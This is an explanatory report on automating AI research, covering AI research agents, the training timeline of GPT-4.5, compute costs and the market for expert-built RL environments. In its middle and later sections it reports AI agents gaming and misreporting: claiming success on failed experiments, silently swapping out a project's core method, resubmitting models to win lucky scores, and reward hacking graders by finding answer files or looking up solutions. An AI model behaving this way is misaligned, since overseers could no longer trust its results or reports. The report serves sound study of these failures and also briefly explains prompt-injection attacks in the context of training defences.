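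Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The agents also had to hand in a paper whether or not they had found anything, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The original authors had far more time and compute, but the shortage of time is unlikely to explain much when an agent stops with half its money left. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

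Earlier attempts give some idea of how fast this is changing. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used models from 2025 to try to turn four ideas into research papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the training code ran into time limits, and the agent replaced the planning method that was the point of the project with a simpler standard one. The agents were also willing to test a hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless.

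The fourth attempt produced a paper with a negative result, which was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still made many of the judgement calls. They picked the four ideas with advice from researchers whose papers had inspired them, stopped most of the failing experiments, and toned down the claims in the final text.

The engineering problems that caused most of these projects to fail had largely disappeared by the time Kirgis and colleagues ran theirs, but the agents still misjudged how much a small experiment can show. The 2025 agents announced success when an experiment had plainly failed, and described their work as the first of its kind. The Opus 4.8 agents instead gave up promising ideas on weak evidence. The two studies used different tasks and software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that judgement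 has improved more slowly than engineering.

### Research with a score

Agents look far better when somebody has already decided how to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train ten known kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the score with the other agents.

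For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

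For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. A person who could see the scores and revise would presumably have done better, but would have cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent.

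Their other comparison is better evidence about taste. They started 30 new runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced researcher's advice on where to start adds little on a problem like this. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human knowledge, because they had all read the same human literature.

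The study also bears on Lambert's two complaints. He is right that agents resemble one another. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95% did. But this didn't seem to hold the agents back much. Their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly, and on some problems they switched technique when another worked better. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original in two extra runs, the scores were as good or better. In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, the more original method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents may be missing some good methods, but they kept finding new things to try without a person setting each task.

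The team also ran a less narrow test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet had to reduce all ten behaviours together, and the set-up rejected any change that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on the audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This task is much closer to real post-training than improving a single number. But the result was still seven points short of the released model, and Lambert expects the difficulty to be in the last few points. The audit also wouldn't show whether behaviours other than those ten had got worse.

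Even when research can be scored, somebody has to decide which results to trust. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation. Software can catch this kind of cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research that has no reliable score, where results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss.

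### "Mostly perspiration"

Anthropic's reply to sceptics like Lambert is that AI advances mainly through incremental work, which agents can already do. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that reply, makes the same case at more length in *Automating AI Research*. He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than discovering general relativity. A few ideas have changed the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But besides the scaling and repairing that Anthropic describes, a lot of research reruns existing experiments with different settings. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he expects systems without that ability to be able to improve themselves, only more slowly. He sees a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could build its own successor without people.

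Lambert agrees with much of this. He thinks agents will take over basic model research and make the industry extremely good at making progress towards known goals, but he doubts that this will produce the next big change of approach.

A weakness of the perspiration argument is that incremental work also takes judgement. Someone has to work out why something broke, whether the repair worked, and whether to persist. The agents in the shadow evaluations started with good ideas but failed when an experiment went badly and they needed to design a better one, which is much closer to Edison's perspiration than to his inspiration.

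Anthropic also suggests that taste may be just another capability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The next-step test gives this some support. Lambert thinks models have stalled at a certain level of human taste in writing, and he expects them to stall in research too, because the range of possible experiments is so wide and the goal so hard to define. Neither the joke example nor the writing example is strong evidence about research.

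### How far the tests decide between the two views

The test results are reasonably consistent. Agents do well when they are given a measure of success and experiments are cheap, and badly when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. So Lambert seems right about what agents could do in mid-2026. But his stronger claim, that the intuition of a few top researchers will remain the limit, goes well beyond the evidence.

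How much this matters depends on how much of frontier research comes with a usable score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the share, and nobody else outside the laboratories does either. People can also increase it by turning open questions into scored ones. Once Chen and colleagues had built their benchmarks, agents could try more than 1,600 methods on them. People were still necessary, but a fairly small amount of human judgement was enough to keep many agents working.

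Researchers also need less taste when experiments take few resources, because they can try more ideas. Suppose an agent's ideas work 2% of the time and an expert's work 20% of the time. With 150 tries, the agent has a 95% chance of at least one success, so the expert's better judgement hardly matters. With three tries, the agent's chance is 6% and the expert's is 49%.

Chen and colleagues' agents were in the first situation, since each attempt needed only half an hour of training. A team testing changes to a frontier pre-training run is much closer to the second. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with bad behaviour that appears only when a model works for days. They propose training a model to forecast whether a change will work before anyone runs it, which would amount to training taste directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea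 Evaluation* (2026) describes an early attempt, in which small models learn from public leaderboards to predict which of two ideas will score higher.

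## Why training a successor takes months

OpenAI spent about 21 months on GPT-4.5, from the start of the project to its release in February 2025. The final training run probably took only three to five of those months. Some of the remaining time went on human work that agents could now do faster, and some went on waiting for computers to finish.

### The calendar of GPT-4.5

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded a conversation with three of the people who had built GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary that quotes the speakers, outlines the project. It began about a year before the training run, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team spent that year planning and checking whether each improvement still helped as models got larger. For the last six to nine months before the run, researchers and systems engineers designed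 the model and the computing set-up together. The team also did "a number of very large de-risking runs", trial runs to find problems before the final one, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the conversation.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run lasted between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, about five months after the run's estimated end, along with the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which describes its training and safety tests.

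| Stage | Time for GPT-4.5 | What mostly limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Throughout | Human work, especially coding |
| Scaling tests | Much of the year before the run | Computation, and waiting for one result before planning the next test |
| Final run | 3 to 5 months | Computation |
| Post-training | Part of the 5 months after the run | Computation, human data, and waiting for each round to finish |
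| Testing and release | The rest of those 5 months | Human work and decisions, and waiting for long tests |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on scattered evidence, which is better for some stages than for others. For example, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it divided the last five months, and the model may have sat idle for part of that time.

### Experiments before the run

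OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax to check whether so small a share was unusual. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

The MiniMax figure is particularly uncertain, because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending measured here, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, while staff debug or wait for the next run. Still, three different companies all spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. OpenAI has since committed to about $50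 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That total includes serving customers, so it doesn't show whether the split has changed.

If AI systems produced far more ideas, those ideas would compete for the same chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about such a future with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, so that they did 900 times as much mental work. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate.

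Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The researchers expected small experiments to gain the most, since writing the code for them usually takes longer than running them. Large experiments would gain less, partly because researchers have already removed most of the bugs at small scale.

Laboratories can replace some large experiments with more small ones, but nobody was sure how many. Some methods only work once a model is big enough. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on small models could reject one of the most useful methods in the field.

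The researchers also disagreed about how much better an AI could be at choosing experiments. One thought people already do this well and that noise in the results limits any further gain. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could matter a lot. Overall, they estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take between six months and five years.

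That is a wide range from five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts. The interviews also date from March 2024, before agents could run experiments on their own. But the point about waiting doesn't depend on how good the agents are. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes agents that search for better model designs in rounds, and each round has to wait until all of its trials finish. Suppose the trials take eight hours and a person needs another eight to study the results and prepare the next round. An agent that did the person's part instantly would only double the number of rounds in a given time.

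### The length of the final run

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

run time = training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Training compute is the total number of calculations the run needs. Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves; the rest is lost to things like moving data between chips.

A training run might need 5 × 10²⁶ operations and use 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut that to about 48 days, but a laboratory may prefer to train for the full 145 days and get a better model.

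Engineers can shorten a run by raising its utilisation. When GPT-4.5's run started, the projected time to completion was around two years, and it kept falling as the team fixed problems. In the example above, a two-year run would mean a utilisation of about 8%. So computation sets the length of a well-tuned run, but human work can determine whether a run takes months or years. Agents look well suited to this work because they can measure speed and try again quickly.

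The formula also shows why a smaller laboratory can finish sooner. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Reflection, an AI company, pre-trained its Beam model in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the parameters active for each token (word fragment) by the number of tokens and by six. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, Beam needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 150 times fewer than in the example.

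### Keeping the run going

Large training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. The chips work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the time, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual intervention.

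Bigger clusters fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would fail about every 26 minutes. If manual interventions also increased in proportion to chips and days, the 145-day example would need about 50, or one every three days. A small team could manage that, as long as most failures are of a kind the software already recognises.

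GPT-4.5 was harder to train. OpenAI had to spread the training over more than one cluster, and its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the system was at the edge of what the team could keep up with. One bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a fault in how PyTorch, a widely used software library, computed a simple sum. Fixing it removed several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

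The team also spent much of the run watching graphs of the model's error. One member guessed that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Stopping for every false alarm would waste a lot of chip time, but ignoring a real problem could ruin weeks of training.

Newer evidence suggests that automation has not eliminated these problems. Beam's pre-training had a goodput of 77%, which is roughly the share of time that went into useful training. That is lower than Llama 3's figure on a smaller cluster, though the two companies may measure it differently. Perfect reliability would have saved Reflection at most about five days.

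People also interrupt training on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions in three months across all the language-model training jobs on the company's production platform, mostly to change the code or test new settings. Meta's staff similarly changed the mix of data during the Llama 3 run, adding more mathematics and non-English text.

Agents have started to do some of the repairs. The agents in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* read the error logs of a failed job, work out whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault, and propose a fix. They also keep a record of successful repairs for later runs. Their changes to the software still go through normal code review, so a repair may have to wait for a reviewer. Anthropic's example of Claude tracing a crash in two hours suggests that agents can handle fairly obscure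 faults. Nobody seems to have shown agents looking after a whole frontier run by themselves.

### How many people a run needs

Altman asked the GPT-4.5 team how many people it would take to build GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, thought it would probably take five to ten, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He had some evidence for this, since OpenAI had already used much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research to train GPT-4o, a model about as capable as GPT-4, with far fewer people.

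Altman contrasted this with the original work, which took "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort". Windows Central reports that he was talking about GPT-4, while Deciphr AI reports that he meant GPT-4.5. In either case, repeating the work would take a small fraction of the original team.

Those five to ten people would have working software, familiar chips, prepared data and a recipe that others had spent years developing, so it doesn't follow that they could build a successor. Daniel Selsam, another member of the team, said that merely knowing something is possible "is a huge cheat code". A laboratory building the most capable model yet doesn't have that advantage, and GPT-4.5 shows how much can go wrong at a new scale.

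But Paino's estimate does show that carrying out a known recipe takes few people, and that most of the labour goes into finding the recipe and making it work at a larger size. Denain and Wu's figures suggest the same about compute, since a competitor who learns what works can skip many of the experiments. So the number of people needed for a new model depends mainly on how much of that discovery and debugging agents can do.

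### Post-training and testing

Post-training used to depend on human work at every step. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds, collecting new human judgements in each one and generating new examples with the latest version of the model. Each round had to finish before the next could start, because staff needed the improved model to see where it was still weak. Adding annotators could shorten the rounds but couldn't let them run at the same time.

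Reinforcement learning has made much of this stage depend more on computation. Reflection trained Beam this way for four weeks on 10,500 chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. This took longer than pre-training and used more than twice as many chip-days. People still had to prepare the tasks, but they didn't have to judge each attempt.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, since the model has to write out its attempts before the software can score them. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and considerably less for reinforcement learning. In the run-length formula, cutting utilisation from 40% to 10% makes the same computation take four times as long.

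Developers partly choose how long to continue training. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as it used more compute on reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. Reflection could presumably have trained Beam for another month and had a better model, or stopped after two weeks with a worse one.

Much of the testing is also computation, and laboratories can run thousands of short tests at once. But if a model needs three days to finish a task, testers must wait three days for the result, however many chips they have. For now, people read the results and decide whether the model is safe to release, which takes more time.

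### The gaps between releases

Laboratories release new models far more often than GPT-4.5's development schedule would suggest. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Anthropic's leading models also came out about half a year apart, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Mythos Preview in April 2026.

A laboratory can finish models more often than the time needed to build each one would suggest, partly because the projects overlap. It can work on the next model while the current one trains, just as a car factory may finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build.

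A new release doesn't always need a new pre-training run. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI made its early reasoning models, such as o1, by training GPT-4o further, with between 1% and 30% of the compute of the original run. If the original run took 145 days, the further training would take between a day and a half and six weeks on the same chips at the same utilisation. It would take longer if utilisation were lower, as it is in reinforcement learning.

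Laboratories can also choose a smaller training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new whole-number generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this as an exception and argues that OpenAI's growing stock of compute leaves plenty of room for larger runs.

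The gap between releases can understate how long an AI would take to build its own successor. When projects overlap, the next model is already half-built by the time the current one can help. The current model can take over the remaining work, but it can't change decisions people made a year earlier without starting again. Only a project that begins after the current model is available gets the full benefit, and that project has to run its full schedule.

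### The months that would remain

Suppose AI did all the thinking, instantly and at least as well as the best staff, with the data ready and the cluster built. Writing code, analysing results and planning the next step would take no time, but running the computers still would.

If the laboratory runs three large tests one after another, each with 5% of the final run's compute, each test takes about a week on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. The final run takes 145 days, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning, as for Beam. The total is about 194 days, a little over six months, before any testing or approval. If the algorithms became three times as efficient and the laboratory used the whole gain to save time, the three tests would take a week altogether and the final run 48 days. With the same four weeks of reinforcement learning, the total would be under three months.

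That is roughly three to eight times as fast as GPT-4.5, which fits the range Forethought's interviewees gave, although they were estimating overall progress. The weakest assumption is the number of large tests that must run one after another. If there were ten instead of three, the slower case would take about seven weeks longer. An AI that could use small models to predict what will happen in large ones might need only one large test.

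So the final run accounts for most of the remaining months, and it takes that long only if the laboratory wants a large new pre-trained model. If the laboratory can get the next improvement by training an existing model further, the wait may be only weeks. But Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning needed a large supply of tasks, and people still help to make those.

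## How human experts produce training data

Pre-training could use text people had already put on the internet, but nothing comparable existed for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that people have to build most of the tasks from scratch, which can take a lot of labour.

A laboratory that is short of data may need more tasks like the ones it has (quantity), better examples of a skill (quality), or examples of a skill that its data doesn't cover (coverage). Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of a finished financial model in Excel, which doesn't show the steps somebody took to build it. Software can often produce more tasks like the existing ones, so laboratories mostly need experts for quality and coverage.

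### What experts make

A demonstration is a worked example, such as a contract clause drafted by a lawyer, that the laboratory trains the model to imitate. This teaches the model what good work looks like and, if the expert records each step, how to produce it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter. They say demonstrations are practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce but the work is hard to score reliably.

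For a preference judgement, an expert reads two answers and picks the better one. The laboratory then trains a second model to give each answer a score, so that the gap between the scores predicts the expert's choice. If two answers score a and b, the usual formula for the chance that the expert prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Experts can choose the better of two answers, and a second model can be trained on those choices to score answers. A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance that the expert prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead to a 95% chance. The second model can then score new answers without the expert. This is useful for qualities that are hard to define, such as whether a letter to a patient has the right tone, but the expert's choice alone doesn't explain why one answer was better.

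A rubric is a marking scheme that lists the reasons for giving or withholding points. For a legal memo, it might give points for citing the right case and for warning about a filing deadline. Another AI model usually marks the attempts, so a rubric that takes an expert two hours to write can be used to score thousands of them. People still write most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, though some companies are trying to get AI models to write them.

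An RL environment is a simulated setting where the model can practise, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, together with the actions the model can take there. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually software, that scores the result. By practising, the model can learn to use tools and recover from mistakes without an expert showing it every step. Laboratories also reuse successful attempts as demonstrations in later training.

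### Building one environment

Suppose a supplier wants to train a model to update a company's financial forecast when new quarterly results come out.

A finance professional, usually a contractor, chooses a task similar to work they have done, writes the instruction and gathers the documents an analyst would have. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being good at prompting matter more for this work than knowing machine learning. It also helps to know how people use the software and what current models get wrong.

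Software can do most of this step for programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that began with about 450,000 proposed code changes on the website GitHub. An automated process kept 21,336, fewer than 5%. An AI model wrote the installation instructions for each one, and software checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. Another method has AI models put new bugs into working code. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Automation works here because programmers had already written the solutions and tests for their own purposes. Bankers don't usually publish their spreadsheets with automatic tests, so someone has to make the equivalent by hand.

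Engineers then build the setting, in this case a working spreadsheet program and a folder of company reports. To copy websites, suppliers often hire developers overseas. A simple copy costs around $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of something as complex as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. But one copy may support hundreds of tasks, and if a $300,000 copy is used for 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Deeptune, a company that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

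AI can write much of the code for these copies, but a researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use it to produce buggy websites that are useless for training. The makers of the original software may be better placed to build a realistic copy, and some have formed partnerships with laboratories.

The finance professional and an engineer must now decide how to score the forecast. The grader can compare a revenue figure with a known answer and change an input to see whether the formulas update correctly. Assessing whether the assumptions are sensible takes judgement, so the expert writes a rubric for an AI model to apply. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a guide to these environments, recommends running the output as code whenever software can test it, and using an AI judge for open-ended quality only where there is "no other option".

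Next, a second expert may solve the task without seeing the first expert's answer. A successful "blind solve" shows that the task is possible and that the instruction includes everything needed. If the second expert makes a different but equally sensible forecast and gets a low score, the grader is wrong. The supplier also has to make sure that the experts did the work themselves. One researcher said it is hard to stop contractors from using an AI model, which would defeat much of the purpose.

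The supplier then checks for reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the task. In the forecasting example, the model might find a file with the expected answers, or type the right totals into cells that should contain formulas. In coding environments, models have looked up the solution in later versions of the same code. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality. Developers run AI models on the task, look at suspicious successes, fix the grader and repeat. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

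AI already does a lot of the checking at some suppliers. Snorkel AI uses experts to devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics but automates much of the quality control, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to involve both human input and automation for the foreseeable future. He has an obvious interest in predicting that human input will still be needed, since his company supplies data made with experts.

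Finally, the developers test whether the difficulty suits the model. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Several interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance in 8 attempts. Computers can measure the pass rate without human help, but a person may have to rewrite a task that turns out too hard or too easy.

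Good tasks also become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the model solves them about 70% of the time. A laboratory can reuse the simulated spreadsheet for its next model, but it will probably need harder forecasting tasks and experts who can write them.

### From crowd work to specialists

Companies used to get much of their training data from large numbers of low-paid workers who did simple tasks, such as labelling pictures. Models can now do many of those tasks, and laboratories increasingly pay for professional knowledge. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that experts' experience and tacit knowledge, meaning what they know but have never written down, now limit AI progress. Mechanize builds environments for laboratories, so it benefits if they believe this, but Forethought notes that data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have also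 moved from crowdsourced data towards specialists with credentials.

In OpenAI's "Project Mercury", for example, more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour, according to El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. They had worked at banks including JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI wanted AI to take over much of the routine work of junior bankers.

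Outside suppliers recruited the participants, who also included business students from Harvard and MIT, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*. The participants worked flexible hours and each built one financial model a week. Building the models themselves let them show steps that finished spreadsheets leave out.

Some of the work is less specialised. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, mentions Japanese tutoring and specialists in internet memes who train xAI's chatbot Grok. Business Insider also interviewed more than 60 data workers around the world. They could earn thousands of dollars a month but often found the work monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes distressing.

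### The size of the trade

Laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. One such supplier, Mercor, which connects laboratories with experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. By June its revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. The Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information reported on and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

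In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that Surge AI's revenue was close to $1 billion a year. Snorkel's annualised revenue passed $350 million in September. Together with Mercor, the two companies bring in about $3.4 billion a year, though the figures are from different months and some of the money comes from other customers.

Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, several competing labs mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they requested. Other suppliers took over much of that work. Turing, an older data company, now sells simulated websites. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies that make RL environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

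Anthropic has been an aggressive buyer of RL environments and is often a new supplier's first customer. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, in Kourabi and Patel's view. It is also building its own team to produce human data, as xAI has done from the start, so payments to outside suppliers understate the total cost. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though that figure includes many kinds of data besides RL environments.

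These sums are small next to the cost of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that company's compute spending at nearly $40 billion a year, so a billion dollars for environments would be about 2.5% of it. If money were the only limit, a laboratory could easily buy several times as much expert data.

Pay varies a lot with the field. Minfin reports that Mercor's experts earn up to $100 an hour. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) cites Mercor's website for a range of $75 to more than $200. In February 2026 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and was paying them over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each, so most must have been working part-time.

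Foody, who runs Mercor, has since written that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train AI models. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so they would have received roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. That is $82 each if split among five million people, so presumably most of them have signed up but do little or no paid work. At $100 an hour, $410 million would cover 4.1 million hours, equivalent to about 3,900 people working full-time over those six months. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of human expertise, may therefore provide less full-time labour than Anthropic's own staff of 5,300.

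Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Mercor expects companies that develop AI models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more training and testing to other businesses, so investors are not simply betting that AI laboratories will keep needing more experts.

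### What 5,000 tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Very complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. We can estimate the labour in a set of 5,000 tasks by assuming that experts receive two-thirds of the price, as at Mercor, and earn $150 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid the bankers it hired.

| Price per task | Price of 5,000 tasks | Expert time per task | Expert time for 5,000 tasks |
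|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1 million | 53 minutes | 4,400 hours |
| $2,000 | $10 million | 9 hours | 44,000 hours |
| $20,000 | $100 million | 89 hours | 444,000 hours |

At $2,000 a task, the set takes about 22 person-years of work. A hundred experts could finish it in 11 weeks working full-time, or in 44 weeks working ten hours a week each.

The estimates of expert time are rough. Engineers may take a larger share of the money than the calculation assumes, leaving less for experts. But a supplier that sells the same task to several laboratories can spend more on it than any one of them pays. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a task's price is a poor guide to how much work went into it.

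With 100 participants each building one financial model a week, Project Mercury would take 50 weeks to produce 5,000 models. OpenAI could certainly afford to hire 1,000 former bankers, who would finish in five weeks, but it would have to find that many good ones and check their work.

Buying cheaper tasks may not save a laboratory money, because it also has to pay for the compute to train on them. Mechanize estimates that this compute costs around $2,400 per task, or $12 million for 5,000 tasks, which is more than the tasks themselves would cost even at $2,000 each. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize argues that a large set of cheap, generated tasks will waste much of this compute because the tasks will be less varied and give weaker feedback. It expected laboratories to choose quality over quantity within about a year. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so its estimate isn't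 neutral, but the reasoning holds even if the real compute cost is only half as high.

### Scarce experts and hasty work

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several frontier laboratories. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise heavily limits how fast suppliers can build these environments. His company is working on environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. To write realistic attacks, it needs red-teamers, people skilled at breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. He said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

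Less skilled people could write more attacks, but they would probably write ones that models already resist, and a model learns nothing from a task it always passes. McIntyre also warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". Some stages of the work can't start until others have finished. A second expert can't solve a task before the first has written it, and developers can't find all the ways to cheat until a model has attempted the task. Hiring more people lets a supplier make more tasks at once, but it doesn't much shorten the time each one takes. A supplier in a hurry can skip the blind solve or accept the first version of the grader, and the laboratory may find out only after it has used its compute.

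One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. A researcher added that good supervisors for this work are hard to find. How scarce experts are probably depends on the field, since there are a great many former bankers but very few people who can reliably break the defences of a frontier model. McIntyre and the founder agree that more money doesn't quickly produce more good tasks, though both sell environments and neither offers figures.

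The difference affects how long the limit will last. If checking is the main problem, AI can relieve it fairly soon, as Snorkel's automated quality control suggests. If the problem is that only a few dozen people know how to do something, better checking won't help much, and the laboratory will have to wait for those people or find a way to teach the model without them. McIntyre thinks the current limits on speed could eventually change. Laboratories are already trying to get around these limits by generating synthetic data and recording experts as they work.

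## Whether AI systems can replace expert data

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has at least partly written. According to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training, most post-training steps now use it, but it has replaced people far more completely in some steps than in others. Models have largely taken over writing example answers, which they do better than most human writers at scale. The evidence is mixed on whether models can replace people in choosing the better of two answers, and benchmarks still need people to establish what a right answer is.

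### Ratings and answers from AI

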